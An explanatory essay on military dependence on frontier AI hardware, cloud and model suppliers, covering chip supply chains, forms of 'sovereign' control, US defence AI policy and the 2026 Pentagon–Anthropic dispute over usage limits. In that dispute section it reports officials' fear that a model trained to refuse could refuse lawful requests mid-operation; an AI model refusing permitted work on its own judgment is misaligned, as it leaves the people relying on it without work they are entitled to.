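# AI as national defence infrastructure, and military dependence on a few suppliers of frontier hardware

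## Frontier AI hardware and how armed forces get it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search drone video, sort intelligence, write routine documents and advise commanders. The most capable of these systems run on specialised computers that very few companies can build. Governments and technology companies now often describe these computers, and the data centres that house them, as infrastructure that national defence depends on, as it does on ports and fuel. If they are right, it matters who makes the machines, who runs them and who could withhold them.

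*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from *accelerators*, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. These chips do a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of the work in an AI model. *Frontier hardware* means the newest accelerators and the memory, networking and servers needed to use them for the most capable models.

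### From a design to a data centre

An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, begins as a design. Engineers lay out circuits with billions of components and test them before anyone makes a physical chip. Nvidia is a "fabless" firm, meaning that it designs chips but has other companies manufacture them. Few firms do both because design and manufacture require such different skills, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026).

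The design goes to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, using lithography to print the pattern of each layer. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, compares them to projectors. Light shines through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and produce features smaller than a virus. One of them weighs 165 tons, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The air in a chip factory must be a thousand times freer of particles than the air in an operating room. A new factory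 can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, so a buyer who loses access to one foundry cannot quickly build a replacement.

An accelerator can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron therefore make *high-bandwidth memory*, a stack of several memory chips with many wires running vertically through it, which lets far more data pass each second. According to Epoch AI, this memory is the most expensive component of an accelerator.

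The memory stacks then travel to TSMC for *packaging*, the step that joins them to the processor. Making everything as one piece of silicon would save energy, but according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, manufacturers can't do this because memory and processors need different manufacturing processes, and the most demanding uses need more circuitry than one piece can hold. The packager therefore lays separate pieces side by side on an *interposer*, a densely wired base that lets them work as one much larger chip. The industry once saw packaging as a low-technology last step. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that it now determines how fast and how hot the finished part runs, and how many finished parts work.

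Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell mount the packaged accelerators in servers and the servers in racks, along with thousands of cheaper parts for networking, power and cooling. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), this is the hardest part of the chain to trace because there are so many parts. Nvidia's NVL72 design puts 72 B200s in one cabinet just over two metres tall. The trade publication I-Connect007 reported an industry count of more than 4,500 packaged chips of all kinds in a single AI server rack. Only a few dozen of those are accelerators, but a buyer needs the others too.

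A full NVL72 rack gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, 72 of them from the accelerators, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts of power. Blown air cannot carry away the NVL72's heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The last step is the data centre, a group of buildings that supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network connections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the main constraint on where companies can build. Many of the largest sites belong to *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. A user on another continent can send a question over the network and get back an answer computed by the accelerators.

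### Training a model and running it

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. To *train* a model, they pass enormous quantities of data through it and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. This is one long process that takes weeks for a large model. To *run* a model, they give it a new input and it produces an output, with no change to the weights. This takes little compute each time but is repeated for every request.

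According to Epoch AI, xAI used around 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train its model Grok 4, on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A 2024 iPad Pro would have needed some 400,000 years to do that many operations, and it lacks the memory to train the model at all. Running a large model takes far less computation, and a frontier model can write a thousand-word answer in about ten seconds. But the machine still needs enough fast memory to hold all the model's weights, and the load grows with the number of users.

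An early military example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017 to find objects in drone video. (The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.) The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* records a 2017 conference talk in which the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, explained the plan. The department was buying GPUs to train its algorithms, and analysts were labelling the training video. The trained algorithms would then go onto government platforms to look for 38 classes of object.

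A military generally needs a large data centre to train a big model or to run a frontier language model for a whole department. Narrower jobs, such as picking out a truck in a video frame or helping the crew of an armoured vehicle find a target, can run on a small computer in the field. Where a job can run depends on the size of the model and on what hardware will fit in the vehicle.

Soldiers mostly don't need a nearby data centre to use language models. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, which is negligible when a model spends ten seconds writing a response. Self-driving vehicles may be different because they can't wait. The calculation also assumes a working connection, which an enemy will try to break in a war. Pentagon planners call this condition "Disconnected, Disrupted, Intermittent, or Limited", and the Defense Information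 Systems Agency's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021) lists such places among those that its commercial cloud has to serve. When the link fails, users immediately lose access to a model in a distant data centre, whereas a trained model on a computer in the field keeps working, although it gradually falls out of date.

### Four ways to obtain compute

A military can own its machines and keep them *air-gapped*, physically separate from outside networks, so that a supplier cannot reach them remotely. In the simplest arrangement, only the military's own staff can touch the system. Google sells an air-gapped form of its cloud that needs no connection to the company, and the customer brings the software in on a portable storage device. But Google sells the hardware and software as one product, so customers cannot install it on hardware they already have.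 A working system takes as few as four racks, and either Google or "a trusted partner" can manage it. Even with an air gap, then, the supplier's employees may still have physical access to the machines, and the military still needs a source of new software and spare parts.

The second option is to rent a *cleared commercial cloud*. The cloud company owns and runs the data centre, and the government approves it for secret work. The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out the requirements for Level 6. The provider must keep the machines physically separate from those of customers outside the federal government, but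 software separation is enough between military users. The controls the provider uses to manage the system must also stay inside the closed environment, according to a guide by the compliance firm Coalfire. Microsoft's version connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, and is operated by cleared US citizens. The people who work on such systems every day are employees of the cloud company who have passed a government background check.

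In the third arrangement, the military gets *a model as a service*. Its staff send requests and receive answers without seeing the machine or the weights. The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil works this way, and more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel used it in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. There can be several companies between the user and the chip. Before the administration tried to ban it from government work, Anthropic's model Claude was used on classified networks inside a toolkit from the software company Palantir, Breaking Defense reported. An analyst using that toolkit relied on Palantir for the software, on Anthropic for the model, and on whoever owned the servers for the hardware.

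Developers also remain involved after delivery. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to arrange for the department to receive the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a study of how the services buy AI, US Navy officer Courtney (2026) doubts that officials can meet this deadline, because approving software for a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. If they do meet it, the department will be taking new software from the same developers all year round.

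Lastly, AI can arrive as *equipment inside a weapon or vehicle*. This is common in the US Army, where, as Courtney describes, the office that buys a ground combat vehicle typically also manages its AI targeting aid, under the vehicle's contract strategy and test plan. In such a case, the government may never have made a separate decision about the chip. Crews and maintainers handle the equipment, but changing it may require the vehicle's main contractor. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells programme managers to insist on interfaces that other companies can work with "without prime contractor support", which suggests that managers can't yet count on having them. Software that the Army has cleared for its office network also needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

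### Five senses of control

Because so many parties can be involved in one system, a claim that a state "controls" its AI is hard to assess without knowing what kind of control is meant. The usual term is *sovereign AI*, which sellers use freely. Google markets its air-gapped product as one of its "Sovereign Cloud solutions", although the company is American and may itself manage the machines. The claim can refer to five different kinds of control.

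- *Location*: the machines stand on the state's territory.
- *Law*: the companies that supply and run the machines answer to that state's courts and government, and no foreign government can give them binding orders.
- *Operation*: people who answer to the state run the system from day to day, and could keep it going without the supplier.
- *Ownership*: the machines belong to the state, or to a company that the state controls.
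- *Manufacture*: factories in the country make the chips and the other critical parts.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Microsoft's secret cloud for the Pentagon is in the United States and under US law. Its operators are Americans with security clearances, but Microsoft employs them and owns the machines. Any advanced accelerators inside it were most likely made in Taiwan. A European defence ministry that installs an air-gapped Google system on its own premises controls the location. It controls operation only if it can trust the "trusted partner", and only until a fault occurs that Google alone can fix. Whether it owns the system depends on the contract. Its legal control is at best partial, since Google is also subject to US law, and it has no control over manufacture.

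Liu and Turobov (2026) drew a similar distinction in *AI supply chain country report*, which maps the countries involved in each step of the AI supply chain. They counted what a country's companies supply separately from the work done on its territory. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of the chain's 137 elements, while work on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while work in Vietnam accounts for four. In their view, neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough by itself to establish government control. The counts don't measure how important each element is, so they can't rank countries by power, but they do show how much a country's role through its companies can differ from its role through its territory.

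### How the United States has bought military AI

Between 2017 and 2025 the Pentagon went from buying chips to also renting data centres, and then to buying access to finished models. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, to identify the computing resources it needed and a way to get them, and to fit algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. In December 2022 the department hired Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply its cloud computing, having started over after a long legal battle about an earlier contract (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). The four share a ceiling of $9 billion over three years, with two optional years after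 that. The department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said the service would cover unclassified, secret and top secret work and reach as far as ships and "a small coral atoll", according to Lopez (2022), in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave contracts to four developers of frontier models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, though the department may spend far less. The announcement (CDAO, 2025) names no chip maker, though none of the four could deliver anything without accelerators. In May 2026 the department made agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

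There are four main positions on what military buyers should do. The first is to treat AI hardware as defence infrastructure and build as fast as commercial companies can supply it, because, in the words of Hegseth's memorandum, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The second is to keep buying from companies, but from more of them and under stricter contracts, because "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put it. The third is public ownership, in which the state owns more of the computing its forces use so that no company can withdraw it or change the terms. The fourth, held outside the United States, is to put compute under national control, because both the supplier and the government behind it are foreign.

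## The case for AI as national defence infrastructure

People who want the Pentagon to build as fast as companies can supply it expect armed forces that use AI well to beat those that don't. They think the United States can stay ahead only by drawing on an industry that already invests hundreds of billions of dollars in computing. In their view, when an official holds out for a better contract or a regulator delays a data centre, the country loses time that it may not be able to make up.

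### The government's version

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump, who calls unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". One of its three parts deals with infrastructure, meaning chip factories, data centres and the power stations that supply them. The plan's military argument, in the text that the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is that advanced compute makes possible "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so the United States should deny it to adversaries. The White House also wants the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency.

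Hegseth turned the idea into orders six months later. His six-page memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), told the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. Staff are to ask how they would have designed each process if today's AI had existed, and then redesign it. Seven "pace-setting projects" come first. One pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help commanders manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

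In the memorandum's four sentences on compute, Hegseth promises "substantial resources" to expand access to it "from datacenters to the edge", where "the edge" means the computers that troops take into the field. He also wants to use the hundreds of billions that private investors are putting into American AI. The department will help set technical standards for secure data centres and will use a computing platform that the administration is building for scientists. Hegseth does not commit the department to owning any computers in this passage. This fits the rest of the memorandum, which lists capital markets among America's military advantages, alongside its computing and two decades of combat data.

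The order to field new models within 30 days of release may tie the department to its suppliers more tightly than the passage on compute does. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," Hegseth writes, and he makes the deadline a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline affects hardware as well as software approval, because developers build new models to run on the accelerators they have. To field a model within a month, the department needs suitable machines already running on its classified networks, which leaves little time to wait for a slower or more independent source of chips.

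Hegseth's central claim is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. A good argument for his view is that a flawed system in service produces failures people can see and fix, whereas nobody counts the losses from a good system stuck in an approvals queue. Hegseth wants troops to try systems in the field, report back within days and get updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". But he estimates neither risk. The metrics he orders cover speed of deployment, amount of use, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models. None, at least in the unclassified text, counts alignment failures, so the department could not tell from them whether the extra speed was worth the risk. The White House had been more cautious. In the AGORA text of the Action Plan, it calls the inner workings of frontier systems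 "poorly understood" and warns that their unpredictability makes them hard to use where lives are at stake.

On 12 January Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas, with Elon Musk as host. The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, lists compute third among six "new rules", after speed and the removal of "blockers". He said the department was "done running a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran an arms race. He promised data centres on military land and named Google, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, SpaceX and Microsoft as partners. The department's news report, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes this as a plan to pursue "its own computing power on its own military installations", but Hegseth never said whether the department or its partners would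 own what they build.

Officials have since described more technologies this way. In October 2026 the department announced a conditional loan to PsiQuantum, which is still trying to build the first commercially useful quantum computer. *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026) lists quantum computing alongside semiconductors and "Super Intelligence" as a foundation of future military advantage.

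### The companies' version

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, usually compares AI with public utilities. At Davos in January 2026 he called it national infrastructure, as essential as electricity and roads, according to New Kerala's *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026). His best-known comparison, with nuclear weapons, came in reply to the investor Brad Gerstner, who suggested in a September 2025 podcast interview that governments now see AI as they saw nuclear technology in the 1940s. "Nobody needs atomic bombs. Everybody needs AI," Huang replied, according to Singju Post's transcript. He called that a very large difference and went on to describe AI as modernised software.

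On the podcast, Huang contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. A few governments own nuclear bombs and hope not to use them, while Huang was describing something every country will use all day, as it uses electricity. This contrast is a better argument for treating AI as infrastructure than the ranking the press made of it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries* described AI as "probably even bigger than building nuclear bombs", and a ranking also appears in the headline of Ho (2026), *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons*.

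Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accepts the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he urged engineers not to "shy away from building sharp tools" for the military. His case depends more on good software and willing engineers than on any particular chip. Sam Altman of OpenAI puts hardware first. In a 2024 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that "infrastructure is destiny when it comes to AI" and called for many more American data centres and power plants to keep authoritarian governments from shaping the technology.

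Gary Wu, chief executive of the cloud company Fluidstack, put the case briefly in a December 2025 press release: "Compute capacity is a strategic national asset." The release, about Fluidstack moving its headquarters to New York, covers jobs, salaries and the company's work for Anthropic but does not mention the armed forces.

### Three meanings of "infrastructure"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz introduced a conversation between Jensen Huang and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, by calling AI infrastructure, economic strategy and national security "all rolled into one" (Huang, Mensch and Midha, 2025). Combining them makes the claim hard to judge, because "infrastructure" can mean at least three things here, and each calls for a different policy.

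"National defence infrastructure" can mean machines without which a military task would stop. The servers behind GenAI.mil meet this definition, at least for the office work that staff now do with it, and so does the computer in an armoured vehicle that helps the crew find targets. A data centre used only to answer shoppers' questions does not, unless the Pentagon has an agreement to take it over in an emergency. A government using this definition should buy reliable access and find out which tasks would stop without it.

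"National defence infrastructure" can also mean infrastructure that must be defended. An enemy may want to attack a data centre even if no soldier uses it, to steal a model's weights or damage the economy. In the AGORA text, the White House wants data centres for military and intelligence work to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It also wants to keep adversaries' equipment out of the American AI industry and the power and telecommunications networks that support it, and it wants officials to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. These measures burden the builders and will often slow them down, which is a problem for people whose main demand is speed.

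It can also mean *an industry that the state must keep alive*. Huang has this in mind when he calls the technology industry a "national treasure" that should be free to compete for its survival. He developed the point in a December 2025 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). His host, John Hamre, called Nvidia "a national security platform". Hamre then distinguished national security in small letters, meaning aircraft carriers, bombers and training, from National Security in capitals, which includes a dynamic economy, productive industry and even fair courts. Huang placed Nvidia's contribution mostly in the second category, saying that a richer country can pay for a stronger military.

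The same is true of oil, banking and Hollywood. If an industry counts as defence infrastructure because it makes the country rich, every successful industry counts. Huang also makes an argument specific to technology, that other countries have a reason to stay on good terms with the United States when they build their economies on American systems. Even so, his category is broad. In the same interview he counted financial services as part of AI infrastructure, because building it takes so much capital.

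The White House and Huang both call compute a matter of national security, but they mean different things by it and disagree about exports to China. The White House argues in the Action Plan that national security requires keeping advanced compute away from adversaries, because they could use it to build military capabilities. Huang argues that by shutting Nvidia out of China, the United States has weakened its national security, because it has conceded the world's second-largest technology market and left Huawei to grow there unopposed. The White House is concerned with the chips' military uses, and Huang with the health of the industry that makes them. Huang still supports some limits on sales. At CSIS he said the first duty was to keep sensitive technology from adversaries and the second was to give American companies "the best and first".

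### The argument step by step

None of these speakers sets out the whole argument, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. AI will decide which armed forces have the advantage.
2. That advantage grows with the amount of compute behind it.
3. Compute that companies build for commercial customers can also serve defence.
4. So the state should speed up the commercial build-out.

The claim that AI will decide military advantage is a forecast. Hegseth writes that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He may well be right, but his memorandum gives no evidence. At SpaceX, he listed AI with hypersonic weapons, long-range drones, directed energy, biotechnology and several other fields in which the United States has to compete. If AI is only one of the things that win wars, the case for treating it as defence infrastructure still holds, but there is less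 reason to put it ahead of the others when money or electricity runs short.

Commercial computing can support secret military work, even though the separation rules for secret clouds prevent the Pentagon from simply moving that work into the nearest data centre when a war starts. Because a trained model is a set of files, a company can train it on a very large commercial cluster and copy the weights to a much smaller cleared site. The armed forces then benefit from the cluster without using it directly. For unclassified work, priority agreements could add capacity in an emergency, much as American airlines have long committed aircraft to the military for wartime. None of this gives the Pentagon control over what companies train or on what terms they supply it, and the rival positions all start from that lack of control.

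Private investors are already spending hundreds of billions, so it is less obvious what the state can add. The industry's answer is mainly electricity and permission to build. Huang said at CSIS that an American AI data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to operation, and that China has twice as much energy as the United States. *How We Win the AI Race*, a post by the GPU rental company CoreWeave, likewise complains that "business is moving as fast as we can" and says government should keep up by expanding power generation, modernising the grid and keeping policy predictable. The White House had already offered much of this in the Action Plan, including federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews. The state would therefore supply what only a state can, which is a sensible division of labour if the build-out is worth having.

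The weakest step in the argument is the one from more compute to military advantage. The people who make the argument repeatedly say elsewhere that the bottleneck is adoption. In the AGORA text, the White House blames "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially by large, established organisations, a description that fits the Pentagon. It asks defence and intelligence officials to track how far American and rival security services have *adopted* AI, but doesn't ask them to track compute in the same way. Hegseth calls adoption rates and cycle time "decisive variables", and he gives far more of the Department of War memorandum to unshared data, slow approvals and hiring than to hardware. Huang said that electricity was invented in Britain but that the Americans applied it faster and more widely, and that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution". If they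 are right, doubling the country's data centres would do little for an army that has to wait six months for its software to be approved.

Huang's assessment at CSIS also suggests that a country can lead by a wide margin in chips and still be in a close race. He divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He put the United States generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in the best models, and China ahead in energy, speed of construction and freely downloadable models. He also worried that the Chinese public was much readier to use AI.

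Defenders reply that adoption itself uses up compute, and that agents working unattended for hours need far more of it than a clerk typing questions. Even if nobody notices a shortage today, there could be one in two years, and if a data centre takes three years to build, the country has to start before the shortage arrives. More compute also helps developers train better models, and a large department would find it hard to run on AI without enough capacity and good models. This is a reasonable case for building ahead of need, but it doesn't show how far ahead to build or that the military would get the extra capacity. Compute in the country isn't automatically available to the armed forces, which is why the White House asked for priority agreements.

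### What it does to call something a security matter

An argument with a weak step can still succeed politically. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how with its theory of *securitisation*. In this theory, saying "security" is an act, as making a promise is. A speaker declares that something of great value faces a threat to its existence, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can act "beyond the established rules of the game" by spending without the usual debate, keeping secrets or overriding objections. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", and ordinary politics continues.

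Hegseth's memorandum follows the pattern closely. The thing of value is American military dominance, and the threat is losing a race. He tells officials to weigh risks and competing interests "as if we were at war", and he sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. This loosens the department's own rules but leaves Congress's in place.

Hegseth hardly has to persuade anyone inside the Pentagon, since he can give orders and, as he told the crowd at SpaceX, those who want to obstruct can "work somewhere else". Legislators, judges and people who live beside a data centre don't take orders from him, so they have to be persuaded. The Justice Department has already told a judge that national security requires the data centres at issue in a Mississippi pollution case (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

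Buzan and his co-authors also observed that a firm can rarely present its own survival as a security matter, because people in a market economy expect firms to fail now and then. It has a better chance if its collapse would bring down something larger. Describing AI as "infrastructure" lets companies make that connection, which helps them argue that the state must keep the industry alive. A cloud company that asked for public help just to avoid losing money would get little sympathy, but it can argue instead that the nation's computing depends on it.

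The theory can't be used to judge whether a threat is real, because a true warning and a false one affect an audience in the same way. Normal procedures are sometimes too slow, but the three scholars generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency treatment removes the scrutiny that might catch a mistake. For AI hardware, that scrutiny includes asking which military tasks need the new capacity and how much they need.

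### The speakers' stake in the answer

Many of the people who make this case sell what they say the country needs. After Nvidia's CEO, Huang, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country should "own the production of their own intelligence", Friedman wrote in *Feed me GPUs* that a man in Huang's job has an incentive to create as much demand for GPUs as he can. Nvidia's account of the speech, Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, called the idea "sovereign AI". In a later copy of the post, Nvidia replaced that phrase with "AI adapted for each country", which sounds less like a matter of state, but kept the line about owning production.

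On the podcast, Gerstner told Huang that sceptics say he just wants to sell more chips, including to China, whatever that means for America. Huang answered that wanting the American economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He added that the sceptics' claims about China had turned out false, in particular the claim that it could never make AI chips.

The reply is logically sound, because a seller can be right about his product, as a shipbuilder is when he says that a navy needs ships. But a speaker's interest does affect how much listeners should rely on his word when they have no other evidence, and Huang's account of the race has varied. On the podcast in September 2025, he said that China was "nanoseconds behind us". At CSIS in December, he said that the United States was generations ahead in chips, but warned against complacency because Chinese chipmaking was growing so fast. Both times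 he concluded that Nvidia should be allowed to compete in China.

Hegseth and the White House don't sell chips, so their agreement with the industry ought to count for more, but their closeness to it weakens that support. Hegseth spoke at SpaceX days after the company won a $739 million contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*, and announced that the department would adopt Grok, a model from another of Musk's companies. He also praised the president's proposal for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, the largest ever, so he too had something to gain from the sense of urgency.

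## The case for several suppliers and strict contracts

Some officials want the Pentagon to keep buying AI from companies, but from several at once, so that no single supplier could hold up a military task. They also want contracts that stop a supplier from restricting or switching off a system that troops are using. The Pentagon adopted this position in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, whose model it relied on for classified work.

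### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, the analysis and command software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. Analysts used it to sort satellite images and drone video and to help identify possible targets, according to BBC reporting cited in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Anthropic supplied Claude under a special usage policy for government customers.

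In September 2025 the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court filing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that it gave up every restriction except two. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a person approving each one.

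The positions hardened in January, when Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode gave him "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working.

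On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused. About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and can be barred from defence contracts. The label usually applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth added that nobody who does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

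### What each side argued

Pentagon officials said they would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Their main argument was that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that a company that adds its own prohibitions is taking part in decisions that belong to the government. Because developers train models to refuse certain requests, officials also feared that a model could refuse in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening.

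Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger American troops as well as civilians. It argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not decisions in the field. The company also denied that it could interfere, telling the court that once Claude is on a classified system, "Anthropic has no ability to access, alter, or shut it down".

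According to Anthropic, the department then changed its argument and said the company could alter Claude before delivering each new version. That is true, and it matters to a department that wants every new model within 30 days of release. But it is equally true of OpenAI, Google and any other company that trains a model and delivers updates, so it is a better reason to use several developers than to exclude Anthropic.

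### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge their use in separate courts. So far each side has won once.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic in March and struck it down on 27 August. She called it "illegal and baseless" and found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

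The other designation rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. The majority read the law to cover any risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes every new version.

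Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" refers to deceptive and subversive acts, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", and a company that openly enforces its contract commits neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

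On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts, though Lin's ruling lets them use it elsewhere.

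If the majority's reading survives, the Pentagon can threaten a company that rejects its terms with something much worse than losing a contract. Anthropic's 2025 contract had a ceiling of $200 million, whereas the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. A threat of that size should produce stricter contracts. It may also discourage companies from selling to the Pentagon, and a policy of using several suppliers depends on having plenty of willing sellers.

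### Seven months to replace one model

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude, which the military was then using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published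 in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said the military was using Claude for this kind of analysis until early October, including in operations against Iran. It is hard to say which account is right, because Michael had a reason to describe a smooth transition and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

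The delay came from the work of connecting a new model, not from a lack of sellers. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American. But Michael said that classified systems need far more integration than a public cloud does, so he couldn't "just turn on a few other models". A former defence official told the BBC much the same, adding that removing a model after integration is painful. Seven months is therefore a fair measure of the Pentagon's *vendor dependence* on Claude, meaning its inability to carry on with a task if one supplier stops. This change involved only software, whereas a change of chips can also mean rewriting the software that runs on them.

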